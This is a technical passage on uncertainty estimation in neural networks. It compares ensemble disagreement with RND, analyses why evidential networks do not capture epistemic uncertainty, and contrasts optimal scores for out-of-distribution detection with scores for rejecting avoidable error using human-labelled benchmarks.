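Disagreement between ensemble members can depend on the training labels, even in a network with one hidden unit and no activation function, $f(x) = v\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$. Suppose every member trains on one input, (1, 0), with a positive label $y$. Each member starts with $v = w_1 \neq 0$ and a random $w_2$ with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Training in infinitely small steps keeps $v$ equal to $w_1$, so fitting the label requires $v^2 = y$. The second feature is zero in the training input, so $w_2$ does not change. At the new input (0, 1), the output is $vw_2$, and its variance across members is $y\tau^2$. Changing the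 label from 1 to 4 therefore quadruples the variance, although the training input is the same. The RND error would not change, because RND never uses the label.

The predictor in RND learns features for copying a random function, and these features may not suit the classifier's task. Applying RND to a trained classifier's features instead lets the labels affect the score through those features, as with certificates.

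Finite width also makes the outputs of an RND model dependent on one another, because they share hidden layers that change during training. A model with 512 outputs may therefore provide less information than 513 separately trained networks. Zanger and colleagues do not determine how closely RND and ensembles match in networks that learn features.

Their experiments are small. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional normal distribution and labelled the training inputs with $x_1+x_2+x_3-2x_1x_2x_3$. They then compared an ensemble of 512 two-layer networks to one RND model with 512 outputs, at increasing widths. As the networks became wider, the average squared difference between the ensemble's variance and the RND error fell sharply, and so did the difference for the Bayesian versions. The two scores also became more closely correlated across test inputs.

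This supports the theorem for simple networks and very little data, but the experiments included no images and no OOD detection task. They also used only one set of labels, so they do not directly test whether the ensemble's variance is independent of the labels. Training the same networks on different labels for the same ten inputs would show how wide the networks have to be before the labels stop affecting the ensemble's variance.

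## Evidential networks and the uncertainty they report

An evidential network is a single network that outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions. The spread of that distribution is the network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so it needs only one forward pass per input and less computation than an ensemble. Critics dispute that the spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, mainly because of the loss functions used to train these networks.

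### Evidence, vacuity and conflict

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, start from an ordinary classifier and replace the softmax with a ReLU. Each of the $K$ outputs is then a non-negative number $e_k$, the evidence for class $k$. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities:

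$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The mean $\hat p$ is the prediction. The vacuity $u$ equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as the total evidence grows. Vacuity comes from subjective logic, a formalism in which part of the belief in an opinion can remain unassigned. The belief in class $k$ is $e_k/S$, and the vacuity is 1 minus the sum of these beliefs.

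Evidence can naturally be read as a count of labelled examples. If a Bayesian starts with every parameter at 1 and then sees 18 labels for the same picture, all "cat", the parameter for cat rises to 19 and the others stay at 1. An evidential network outputs the number 18 without counting any labels.

The table shows three possible outputs of a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits. The last two columns give the entropy and mutual information as in the previous section, but computed from the Dirichlet instead of the ensemble members.

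| Evidence | Mean prediction | Vacuity | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 0, 0) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 3/21 = 1/7 | 0.38 | 0.040 |
| (9, 9, 0) | (0.48, 0.48, 0.05) | 3/21 = 1/7 | 0.85 | 0.043 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3/3 = 1 | 1.10 | 0.265 |

The first output would suit a clear picture of a cat, the second an animal seen from behind, and the third an aeroplane. Vacuity is the same for the first two because their total evidence is equal, so it separates ignorance from conflict between classes. The entropy of the mean does not, because it rises under both ignorance and conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a restaurant-review classifier receives a sentence about deep learning. A softmax classifier may confidently call the sentence positive, while an evidential one should output no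 evidence for either sentiment.

Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the intended behaviour by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network labels it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 at larger rotations, both with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rises sharply from about 50 degrees.

### The training loss and its regulariser

The loss of Sensoy and colleagues is the squared error of a prediction drawn from the Dirichlet, averaged over all such predictions. With $y_k = 1$ for the labelled class and 0 for the others, it is

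$$L = \sum_k \left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The first term is the error of the mean, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as the total evidence grows. For a photograph labelled "cat", the three outputs in the table have losses of 0.02, 0.53 and 0.83. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses, but these produced too much evidence.

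The regulariser penalises evidence for the wrong classes. It resets the parameter of the labelled class to 1, which gives a new list $\tilde\alpha$, and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet is from the uniform one:

$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, to keep the network from converging too early to zero evidence for difficult images. For the label "cat", the output (18, 0, 0) has no penalty, while (9, 9, 0) leaves parameters of (1, 10, 1) and has a penalty of 2.29.

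This penalty works against the distinction in the table. Suppose half of the rear views are labelled "cat" and half "dog". With the penalty at full weight, the output (9, 9, 0) has a loss of 2.82 for either label, compared with 0.83 for an output with no evidence. Among outputs with equal evidence for both animals, the average loss is lowest when each has evidence of about 0.25, which makes the vacuity 0.86. A well-trained network would therefore report near-total ignorance about a kind of picture that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

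Sensoy and colleagues want the total evidence to shrink to zero for a training input that the network cannot classify correctly. High vacuity could then mean either a familiar picture with ambiguous labels or an unfamiliar input, such as an aeroplane.

Clear pictures of cats have the opposite problem. The regulariser never penalises evidence for the labelled class, so the loss keeps falling as that evidence grows. Vacuity approaches zero whether the training set contains 1,000 such pictures or 10, and how close it gets depends partly on when training stops.

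### Posterior networks and evidential regression

Nothing in the loss above controls the evidence for inputs unlike the training data. Posterior networks address this by computing evidence from a density model. A feature extractor $f$ turns the input into features $z = f(x)$, a normalizing flow estimates their density within each class, and the parameters are

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + N_k\,p(z\,|\,k)$$

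where $N_k$ is the number of training examples of class $k$. Far from all the training features, the densities approach zero and the vacuity approaches 1.

Adding up the evidence over the classes gives $N\,p(z)$, the number of training examples times the overall density of the features, so the vacuity is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + N\,p(z)}$$

For a given network, this ranks inputs in the same order as $-\log p(z)$, so the vacuity of a posterior network is a density score on learned features, much like DDU's, and has the same weakness. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, trained a posterior network with only two features so that they could plot the feature space. The density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the feature extractor had placed OOD images in the same region as ID images.

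Evidential regression applies the same approach to numerical outcomes. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a normally distributed outcome. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}\;\text{(aleatoric)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\mu) = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}\;\text{(epistemic)}$$

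### Why labels do not determine the spread

The criticism starts from the fact that each training photograph usually has one label. Dirichlet parameters of (19, 1, 1) and (190, 10, 10) have the same mean, so both give the label "cat" a probability of 19/21. Their vacuities are 1/7 and 1/70, but single labels cannot show which is right. More labels for the same photograph would give a more precise estimate of its true class probabilities, but they still wouldn't determine the vacuity.

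*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert et al., 2024) divides evidential losses into two groups. An inner loss averages the predictions, then compares the average with the label. For a classifier, it depends only on the mean, so it has the same value for the Dirichlet parameters (19, 1, 1) and (190, 10, 10).

Evidential regression with an inner loss has a similar problem. The likelihood of an outcome depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 2$, the settings $\nu = 4, \beta = 1.6$ and $\nu = 0.25, \beta = 0.4$ therefore fit any data equally well. The first gives an aleatoric variance of 1.6 and an epistemic variance of 0.4, and the second swaps these values.

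An outer loss, such as that of Sensoy and colleagues, computes the error of each possible prediction and averages them. For any fixed mean, this loss is lowest when the predictions have zero spread. Jürgens and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible network, one minimiser puts all its weight on a single prediction. A network at this minimiser would report no epistemic uncertainty, even after training on very few examples.

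Engineers therefore add a regulariser that penalises narrow distributions, and its weight determines how much spread remains. Jürgens and colleagues describe the result as an "uncertainty budget" for the training inputs. The criticism also requires that the budget's size not depend on how much data the network had, since otherwise the budget could still be informative.

### The fixed target

Shen and colleagues show that for a large class of evidential methods it does not. Belief Matching, one of these methods, minimises

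$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))}\left[-\log\pi_y\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\right]$$

Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ at $x$. Averaging the loss over labels replaces $-\log\pi_y$ with $-\sum_k\eta_k\log\pi_k$. The best distribution is then proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}$, which is a Dirichlet with parameters

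$$\alpha_k^*(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}$$

A Bayesian who had seen $n$ labels for this input, in the proportions $\eta$, would have the parameters $1 + n\,\eta_k$. The loss therefore produces the posterior for $1/\lambda$ labels, regardless of how many labels there actually were. If $\lambda = 1/18$, the first two rows of the table above show the outputs for a clear cat and an evenly ambiguous rear view. These outputs stay the same if the training set becomes ten times as large.

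Setting $\lambda$ to $1/n$ would give the right posterior for an input with exactly $n$ labels. But one value of $\lambda$ applies to the whole training set, and photographs almost never repeat, so someone would have to decide which ones count as examples of the same thing. Posterior networks don't solve this problem, even though their density formula contains the number of training examples, because they minimise an equivalent loss and so have the same target. If the number of examples doubles, training can offset the change by spreading the features over twice the volume.

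The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. Shen and colleagues tested it by training on datasets of increasing size and measuring the average mutual information on held-out inputs. Accuracy improved with more data, while the mutual information stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, although the label noise was the same. Earlier work by Bengs and colleagues also concluded that evidential uncertainty does not vanish, but Shen and colleagues found errors in two of its proofs. In both, the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point was given as 0 instead of minus infinity.

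The formula does not cover the original method of Sensoy and colleagues, because squared error leads to a target with no simple expression and because Shen and colleagues analyse a version whose regulariser also penalises evidence for the correct class. The calculations in the section on the training loss still lead to a similar conclusion, since the evidence for rear views is 0.25 and the evidence for clear cats grows without limit, regardless of the number of examples.

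### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

If a network computes its parameters as $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, then the logarithm of the vacuity is

$$\log u = \log K - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which is the energy score of the previous section plus a constant. The two scores therefore rank inputs identically. Since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, an ordinary classifier's training loss leaves the level of the energy open. The evidential loss fixes it on the training inputs, by pulling $\sum_k e^{z_k}$ towards $K + 1/\lambda$.

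Shen and colleagues compare this with an existing detector that trains a classifier to have low energy on ID images and high energy on a set of OOD examples. They conclude that evidential methods are better understood as OOD detectors of this type than as measures of epistemic uncertainty. Two of their experiments support this reading:

- On CIFAR-10, they varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and smaller values always improved the average AUROC over four OOD datasets. At 0.0001, the target amounts to 10,000 labels for every training image, a figure with no basis in the data.
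- They replaced the loss with a plain squared error between $\log\alpha_k$ and the logarithm of a fixed target, which is $1 + 1/\lambda$ for the labelled class and 1 for the others. Detection was about as good, so the theory behind the original losses seems to matter little for this task.

The energy interpretation explains what happens on training inputs better than it explains detection. Without OOD examples, no term in the loss raises the energy of unfamiliar inputs. In a test with three clusters of points in a plane, Belief Matching failed to distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them. But after training on CIFAR-10, it detects images of house numbers as OOD very well, probably because image networks respond differently to unfamiliar pictures, for instance with weaker features and so smaller logits.

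### Comparison with a reference distribution

Jürgens and colleagues define a reference for what the spread should be if it is to describe uncertainty from limited data. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and collecting the predictions at a given input. The reference is the distribution of these predictions, and an evidential network trained on one of the sets should ideally output a distribution close to it.

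Their simulation has two classes and a single input $x$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The true probability of the first class is $0.5 + 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so the labels are noisy. They trained networks with two hidden layers on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points, and drew 100 training sets of each size to estimate the reference.

Without a regulariser, the outer loss produced distributions almost concentrated on one point, as the paper's theorem predicts. With a regulariser of weight 0.01, the distributions were wider but still far from the reference, especially for $x$ above 0.5, where there were no training data. The distance from the reference remained relatively high at every weight tried from 0 to 0.5.

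Shen and colleagues' formula helps explain this. At a true probability of 0.7 and a weight of 0.01, it gives a standard deviation of 0.045 regardless of the size of the training set. The spread of predictions from a well-fitted model, however, would typically shrink about threefold as the training set grows from 100 to 1,000 points. A weight chosen to match the reference at one input and one sample size would therefore be wrong elsewhere.

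A second experiment repeated the training 40 times on the same 1,000 points, changing only the starting weights. With the unregularised outer loss, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the unregularised inner loss, the evidence differed widely between runs, as expected if the data do not determine it.

Jürgens and colleagues present the reference as a pragmatic standard, not as the true epistemic uncertainty. It depends on the architecture and the optimiser, and it would be narrow for a network that makes the same mistake on every training set. A Bayesian might prefer another standard, but evidential networks' failure to respond to sample size would count against them under any standard in which more data reduces epistemic uncertainty.

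### Detection in a single pass

Defenders of evidential networks can cite their results in detecting OOD inputs. A score can be useful for ranking inputs even if its size means nothing, because unfamiliar inputs only need to score higher than familiar ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent from Shen and colleagues' tests, which used CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and mutual information as the score.

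| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Sensoy and colleagues' method | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Posterior network, one density per class | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Posterior network, single density | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Prior network, trained with OOD images | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
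| Distilled ensemble | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Distilled dropout | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

The top three methods detect most OOD images with the computation of a single network, but evidential networks succeed less reliably than these rows suggest. The posterior network with a single density ranks most OOD images below ID images by mutual information, yet the entropy of the same Dirichlet gives an AUROC of 67.0% on SVHN. Although the prior network learns from real OOD examples, it does worse than methods that use none. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to batch normalisation, a standard network component, and removing it improved the prior network's detection. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues place evidential networks among the weakest methods for far-OOD detection.

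The last three rows come from networks that output a Dirichlet distribution but learn it from other models. For the distilled bootstrap, Shen and colleagues train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the data, and then fit one evidential network to all 100 predictions for each training image. The target is a set of predictions instead of one label, so the data do determine a spread. The network's epistemic uncertainty fell towards zero as the training set grew.

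Adding model uncertainty improves detection only slightly on CIFAR-10, where the distilled bootstrap averages 94.9% over the four datasets and Belief Matching 94.3%. Their AUROCs for finding misclassified test images are also close, at 90.3% and 90.1%. The case for adding it is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the distilled ensemble averages 75.7% and Belief Matching 70.6%. But distilled dropout averages only 59% there, so the quality of the original predictors matters.

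Distillation still needs only one pass per input, but it requires training all the original models first. The distilled network also learns their disagreement only on training images. The original classifiers might disagree strongly about an aeroplane, but the distilled network isn't trained on those predictions and has to extrapolate from cats and dogs.

### Closer to a one-class score than to an ensemble

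An evidential network trained directly on labels behaves more like a one-class score than like ensemble disagreement. Its vacuity has the same target, $K/(K+1/\lambda)$, at every training input, so the tabby and the rarer hairless cat should get the same value. A support-estimating score would also give them equal values, but ensemble disagreement normally would not.

Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential scores may act as density estimates in feature space, but they call for more research before concluding this. The formula for vacuity in posterior networks supports their suggestion. For networks that output evidence directly, the fixed target is the same in dense and sparse regions, which suggests that the score estimates the support of the data rather than its density.

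The resemblance is incomplete because the evidence depends on the labels. Under the original loss, a common rear view can have high vacuity merely because its labels conflict, whereas its one-class score and ensemble disagreement should both be low.

Distilled networks belong with ensembles because they learn to reproduce the disagreement between models. To interpret a particular evidential network's uncertainty, an engineer can train the network on a tenth of the data and again on all of it. If accuracy improves while the average uncertainty on held-out ID inputs stays the same, the score does not measure how much the network has left to learn, though it may still be useful for detecting OOD inputs.

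## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting avoidable error are different tasks

The best possible scores for detecting OOD inputs and for predicting avoidable error are different. Paplhám and colleagues derive both scores, then test whether methods that do well at one task also do well at the other.

### The best score for detecting OOD inputs

Suppose the cat-dog classifier's OOD inputs are wild foxes and wolves, and a detector can distinguish only four kinds of appearance.

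| Appearance | Share of ID pictures | Share of OOD pictures | OOD share divided by ID share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox-like | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Wolf-like | 0.08 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Typical cat or dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Hairless | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

If the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of ID pictures, it can flag either the fox-like or the hairless ones. Flagging the fox-like pictures catches half of the OOD pictures, while flagging the hairless ones catches none. If it is allowed to wrongly flag 9%, it should flag both the fox-like and the wolf-like pictures, which catches 90% of the OOD pictures. The best detector first flags the kinds with the highest ratio of OOD to ID pictures. Fox-like and hairless pictures would get the same density score, because they are equally rare in the training data.

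The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, extends this to any pair of distributions. Let $p_{id}(x)$ and $p_{ood}(x)$ be the densities of ID and OOD inputs. Let $C(x)$ be 1 if a detector flags $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $C^*$ be the detector that flags $x$ when $p_{ood}(x)/p_{id}(x) > \tau$. For any other detector $C$,

$$\int \left(C^*(x)-C(x)\right)\left(p_{ood}(x)-\tau\,p_{id}(x)\right)dx \;\geq\; 0$$

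The second bracket is positive wherever $C^*$ flags an input, and there the first bracket cannot be negative. Everywhere else, the second bracket is zero or negative and the first cannot be positive. The product is therefore never negative. Multiplying out gives

$$TPR(C^*)-TPR(C) \;\geq\; \tau\left[FPR(C^*)-FPR(C)\right]$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If $C$ raises no more false alarms than $C^*$, the right-hand side is at least zero, so $C$ cannot catch more OOD inputs. This holds at every threshold, so no score has a higher AUROC or a lower FPR@95 than the ratio.

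The ratio depends on the OOD distribution, which a one-class score does not use. For example, if ID and OOD inputs follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 2 respectively, the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$ and has an AUROC of 0.92. A perfect estimate of the training density instead ranks inputs by their distance from 0. It raises false alarms far to the left, where OOD inputs are even rarer than ID inputs, so its AUROC is 0.86. A density score is optimal if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, which is the assumption behind SVDD's small ball.

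The ratio also does not depend on labels, predictions, loss or the size of the training set. At $x = 3$ in the bell-curve example, the ratio is about 55. With a million training inputs, about 1,350 lie beyond 3, which may be enough to learn the right answer there. The avoidable error would then be close to zero, but the ratio would still be about 55.

### The best score for rejecting avoidable error

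If the classifier may withhold 10% of its predictions and the aim is to minimise the average regret of the rest, the best choice is to withhold the 10% with the highest regret. Franc and Paplhám proposed this task for epistemic uncertainty. Selective prediction instead aims to minimise the total expected loss of the accepted predictions, and the best score for that is the aleatoric part plus the regret, $A(x)+R(x)$.

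Many applications need to limit both. Paplhám and colleagues prove that if an engineer sets a limit on the average loss and another on the average regret, and wants to accept as many inputs as possible, the best score has the form

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,R(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

The limits determine $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the score ranks inputs by total expected loss, and at $\lambda = 1$ by regret alone. If the model correctly predicts 0.5 for the rear view, the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the regret is 0. For the earlier blurred cat, the aleatoric part is 0 and the regret is 0.51. Selective prediction at $\lambda = 1/2$ therefore rejects the rear view first, but the blurred cat ranks first once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.58.

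Unlike the best OOD score, these scores don't include the density of the inputs, so a common picture and a rare one with the same regret get the same score.

### Why mutual information and variance estimate regret

A Bayesian predictor estimates its regret by averaging over the candidate truths $\theta$, as described earlier. Under logarithmic loss, if $\theta$ were correct, the regret of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ would be

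$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)} = -\sum_y p_\theta(y)\ln\bar p(y) \;-\; H(p_\theta)$$

Averaging over the candidates turns $p_\theta$ in the first term into $\bar p$, so that term becomes the entropy $H(\bar p)$. The second term becomes the average entropy of the candidates. The first term minus the second is the mutual information.

Under squared loss, if $\theta$ were correct, the regret would be $(\bar\mu-\mu_\theta)^2$, where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean outcome under $\theta$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average of these means. The average regret is, by definition, the variance of $\mu_\theta$.

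Both results are averages over the model's candidates, while the actual regret depends on the true probability. Suppose two equally plausible candidates give cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.7, and the mutual information is 0.10. If the true probability is 0.1, far from both candidates, the regret is 0.79. The estimate is reliable only if at least one candidate is close to the truth, and a handful of networks with the same architecture may not include one.

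### A one-dimensional example

Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem in which they know the truth exactly and can calculate the best score for each task. The inputs lie between 0.01 and 1, and the problem has three distinctive regions:

- **A fast-varying target on the left.** The true curve is based on $\sin(0.2/(x+0.16)^3)$, which completes more than four cycles between 0.01 and 0.1 and fewer than two over the rest of the range. There is very little noise here.
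- **A thinly sampled region around 0.4.** The training density is cut to 2% of its normal value.
- **Large noise on the right.** The noise variance is $4x^4+0.001$, so it reaches about 4 at the right end.

One experiment fitted a Bayesian linear regression to 50 training points, using features that can represent the true curve exactly. The model was then tested on inputs spread evenly over the range, and this even distribution also served as the out-of-distribution (OOD) distribution. For each score, the experiment selected the 20% of inputs ranked highest.

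| Task | Best score | Inputs it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting OOD inputs | Even density divided by training density | Where training data are sparse, above all around 0.4 |
| Rejecting avoidable error | Squared distance between the fitted and true curves | Where the fit is wrong |
| Rejecting total error | The same distance plus the noise variance | The noisy right end |

Inputs selected for both total error and OOD detection make up at most 1% of the two selections combined. For total error and avoidable error, the figure is 26%. Since these two selections are the same size, about two-fifths of the inputs with the highest avoidable error are also among those with the highest total error, which lie mostly at the noisy end. Avoidable error excludes noise, but noisy labels pull the fitted curve away from the true one. Most of the other inputs with high avoidable error are probably on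 the left, where the fit misses the rapid oscillations.

The three regions are not perfectly separate. Outside the thin region, the training density rises in proportion to $x$, so only about one of the 50 training points is likely to fall below 0.1. The fit on the left is poor partly because data are scarce there, so the best OOD score should select some of those inputs too. The example still shows that scarce data alone need not cause large errors. The true curve changes slowly around 0.4, so a model can interpolate across the thin region with less risk of a large error.

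### Fourteen methods and repeated human labels

Measuring regret on real images requires the true label probabilities, for which Paplhám and colleagues substituted the votes of many people. They used three sources:

- **CIFAR-10H** has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The near-OOD images came from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD images included digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.
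- **DCIC** is a collection of eight real-world datasets with several labels per image, on subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy. For each dataset, the OOD images came from the others.
- **APPA-REAL** contains photographs of faces and several people's guesses at each person's age. The near-OOD images were drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector had mistaken for human faces.

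The fourteen methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, SNGP, DDU, evidential networks and posterior networks. Both tests used the same trained networks.

To measure how well a score predicts regret, they accepted inputs one at a time, starting with the lowest score. They calculated the average regret of the accepted predictions after each step, averaged these values, and rescaled the result so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one. Suppose three pictures have regrets of 0, 0.1 and 0.8. Accepting them in that order, which is the best possible, gives averages of 0, 0.05 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.117. A random order has an expected mean of 0.3. A score that reverses the last two pictures has a mean of 0.233, so its rescaled error is 0.64.

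The methods were then ranked by regret and by AUROC, and the two rankings were compared by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The loss was log loss for the classifiers and absolute error in years for the age predictions.

| Data | Regret and near-OOD rankings | Regret and far-OOD rankings | Regret rankings from two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
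| DCIC, median | – | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

The last column compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, except on DCIC, where the test images also change. Its values are high, so chance differences between runs explain little of the disagreement on CIFAR-10H. The DCIC medians cover five of the eight datasets because, on the other three, the regret rankings from different seeds did not agree well enough to be useful.

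### What a correlation between rankings can show

A method's rank in near-OOD detection is only weakly related to its rank in predicting regret, with a correlation of 0.18. The scores may still be related across individual images, and a method may still do well at both tasks. The correlation also ignores the size of the differences between methods. Thirteen of the fourteen methods have near-OOD AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.90 on CIFAR-10H, so a small improvement can move a method up several ranks.

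With only fourteen methods, the correlations are also imprecise. If we treat the methods as a random sample of possible methods, the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is possible. NatPN, a posterior network with a single density for all classes, came last in both rankings and has a large effect on the correlations. Without it, they fall from 0.18 and 0.04 to about −0.03 and −0.20.

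The correlation between regret and OOD detection also depends on the loss and the training labels. On CIFAR-10H, measuring regret by the Brier loss or by wrong labels alone gives correlations from 0.22 to 0.53. The higher agreement on APPA-REAL comes from networks trained on the full distribution of age guesses. When the networks learned only the median guess for each face, the correlations dropped to 0.17 and 0.02.

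Ranking the methods by ordinary error prediction matched the regret ranking much more closely. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings by selective prediction and by regret had a correlation of 0.96. An engineer without repeated labels might therefore use selective prediction as a substitute for regret, but the agreement depends on the data. On Treeversity#6, one of the DCIC tree datasets, the correlation was only 0.25 for networks trained on the annotators' votes.

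### How density-based and evidential methods placed

The table shows results for seven methods on CIFAR-10H, with each method's rank among the fourteen in brackets. SWAG samples networks from a Gaussian fitted to snapshots of the weights taken late in training. PostNet is the posterior network with one density per class. The last column shows the average regret of the accepted predictions before rescaling.

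| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Error in ordering regret | Average accepted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) | 0.156 (4) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) |
| PostNet | 0.837 (6) | 0.888 (7) | 0.576 (13) | 0.319 (12) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |
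| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) | 0.370 (3) | 0.122 (2) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) | 1.858 (14) | 0.514 (13) |

SWAG's results differed most clearly between the two tasks. It was among the weakest detectors, but it ranked predictions by regret better than every method except the evidential network, and its accepted predictions had the lowest average regret.

The evidential network ranked first but also had the highest average accepted regret of all, which makes its ranking less impressive. Underconfidence could explain both results. If a ten-class evidential network puts all its evidence on the correct class, it gives that class a probability of $1-0.9u$, where $u$ is the vacuity. For a picture that every annotator labels the same way, the regret is then $-\ln(1-0.9u)$, which rises with $u$, so vacuity would rank such pictures perfectly by regret even if the regret were large. Underconfidence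 cannot be the full explanation, because the evidential network came only thirteenth under the Brier loss, where its score was a different one computed from the same Dirichlet distribution.

The rankings also change between datasets. On DCIC, with networks trained on the annotators' votes, DDU had the highest average AUROC, at 0.921, but ranked fourteenth of fifteen methods in ordering regret, with an error of 0.949, barely better than random. On APPA-REAL, it was last in ordering regret and close to last in detection. PostNet ranked thirteenth in ordering regret on CIFAR-10H but first on APPA-REAL, where its age predictions were the least accurate of all the methods. The evidential network was the best at detecting far-OOD images on APPA-REAL but ranked tenth in ordering regret.

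Ranking by the unscaled regret, which rewards good predictions as well as good ordering, does not strengthen the correlation between the two tasks. On CIFAR-10H, this ranking's correlation with OOD detection is 0.14 for near-OOD images and 0.10 for far-OOD images.

### Does the benchmark measure epistemic uncertainty?

Annotators' votes only approximate the true label probabilities, but random variation in the votes is a minor problem on CIFAR-10H. For an image with two plausible labels, the variation in fifty votes adds about 0.01 to the measured regret of a perfect prediction, while the average regret of an ordinary network in the benchmark was 0.34. With five votes, it would add about 0.1.

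A more serious problem is that the CIFAR-10 networks learned from one label per image, while the test compares their predictions with the spread of fifty people's votes. A network that confidently gives the official label for an ambiguous image therefore has high regret. Some of the measured regret may be overconfidence about ambiguous images and have little to do with a lack of similar training examples. The results are consistent with this: in thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate ranked CIFAR-10H images by regret better than the epistemic estimate did, and on DCIC, training on people's votes lowered regret from a median of 59% of the expected loss to 37%.

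Measured regret also includes errors from a network's architecture and training. Mutual information isn't meant to measure those errors, so a poor result in this benchmark doesn't prove that it is a poor estimate of the uncertainty caused by limited data. Still, more data reduces at least part of the regret. When Paplhám and colleagues retrained a network on randomly chosen images, its average regret fell from 2.19 with 2,000 labels to 0.59 with 10,000.

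The two tests also use different inputs. The regret test covers only ID images, because an aeroplane has no true probability of being a cat or a dog, whereas OOD detection depends on how ID and OOD images compare. A low correlation between the rankings may therefore partly reflect how each method behaves on OOD images. The one-dimensional example avoids this problem because every input has a known correct answer.

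These objections don't affect the mathematical result. The density ratio is computed without the labels that regret depends on, so any agreement between the two depends on the particular data.

### Epistemic uncertainty as a lack of nearby data

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz would reject regret as the standard. They divide uncertainty into approximation error from a model that is too simple, aleatoric uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty. They set approximation error aside because neural networks can in principle represent almost any function. They define epistemic uncertainty as the error due to a model's lack of experience in some region of feature space, and conclude that it must be inversely proportional to the density of training examples there.

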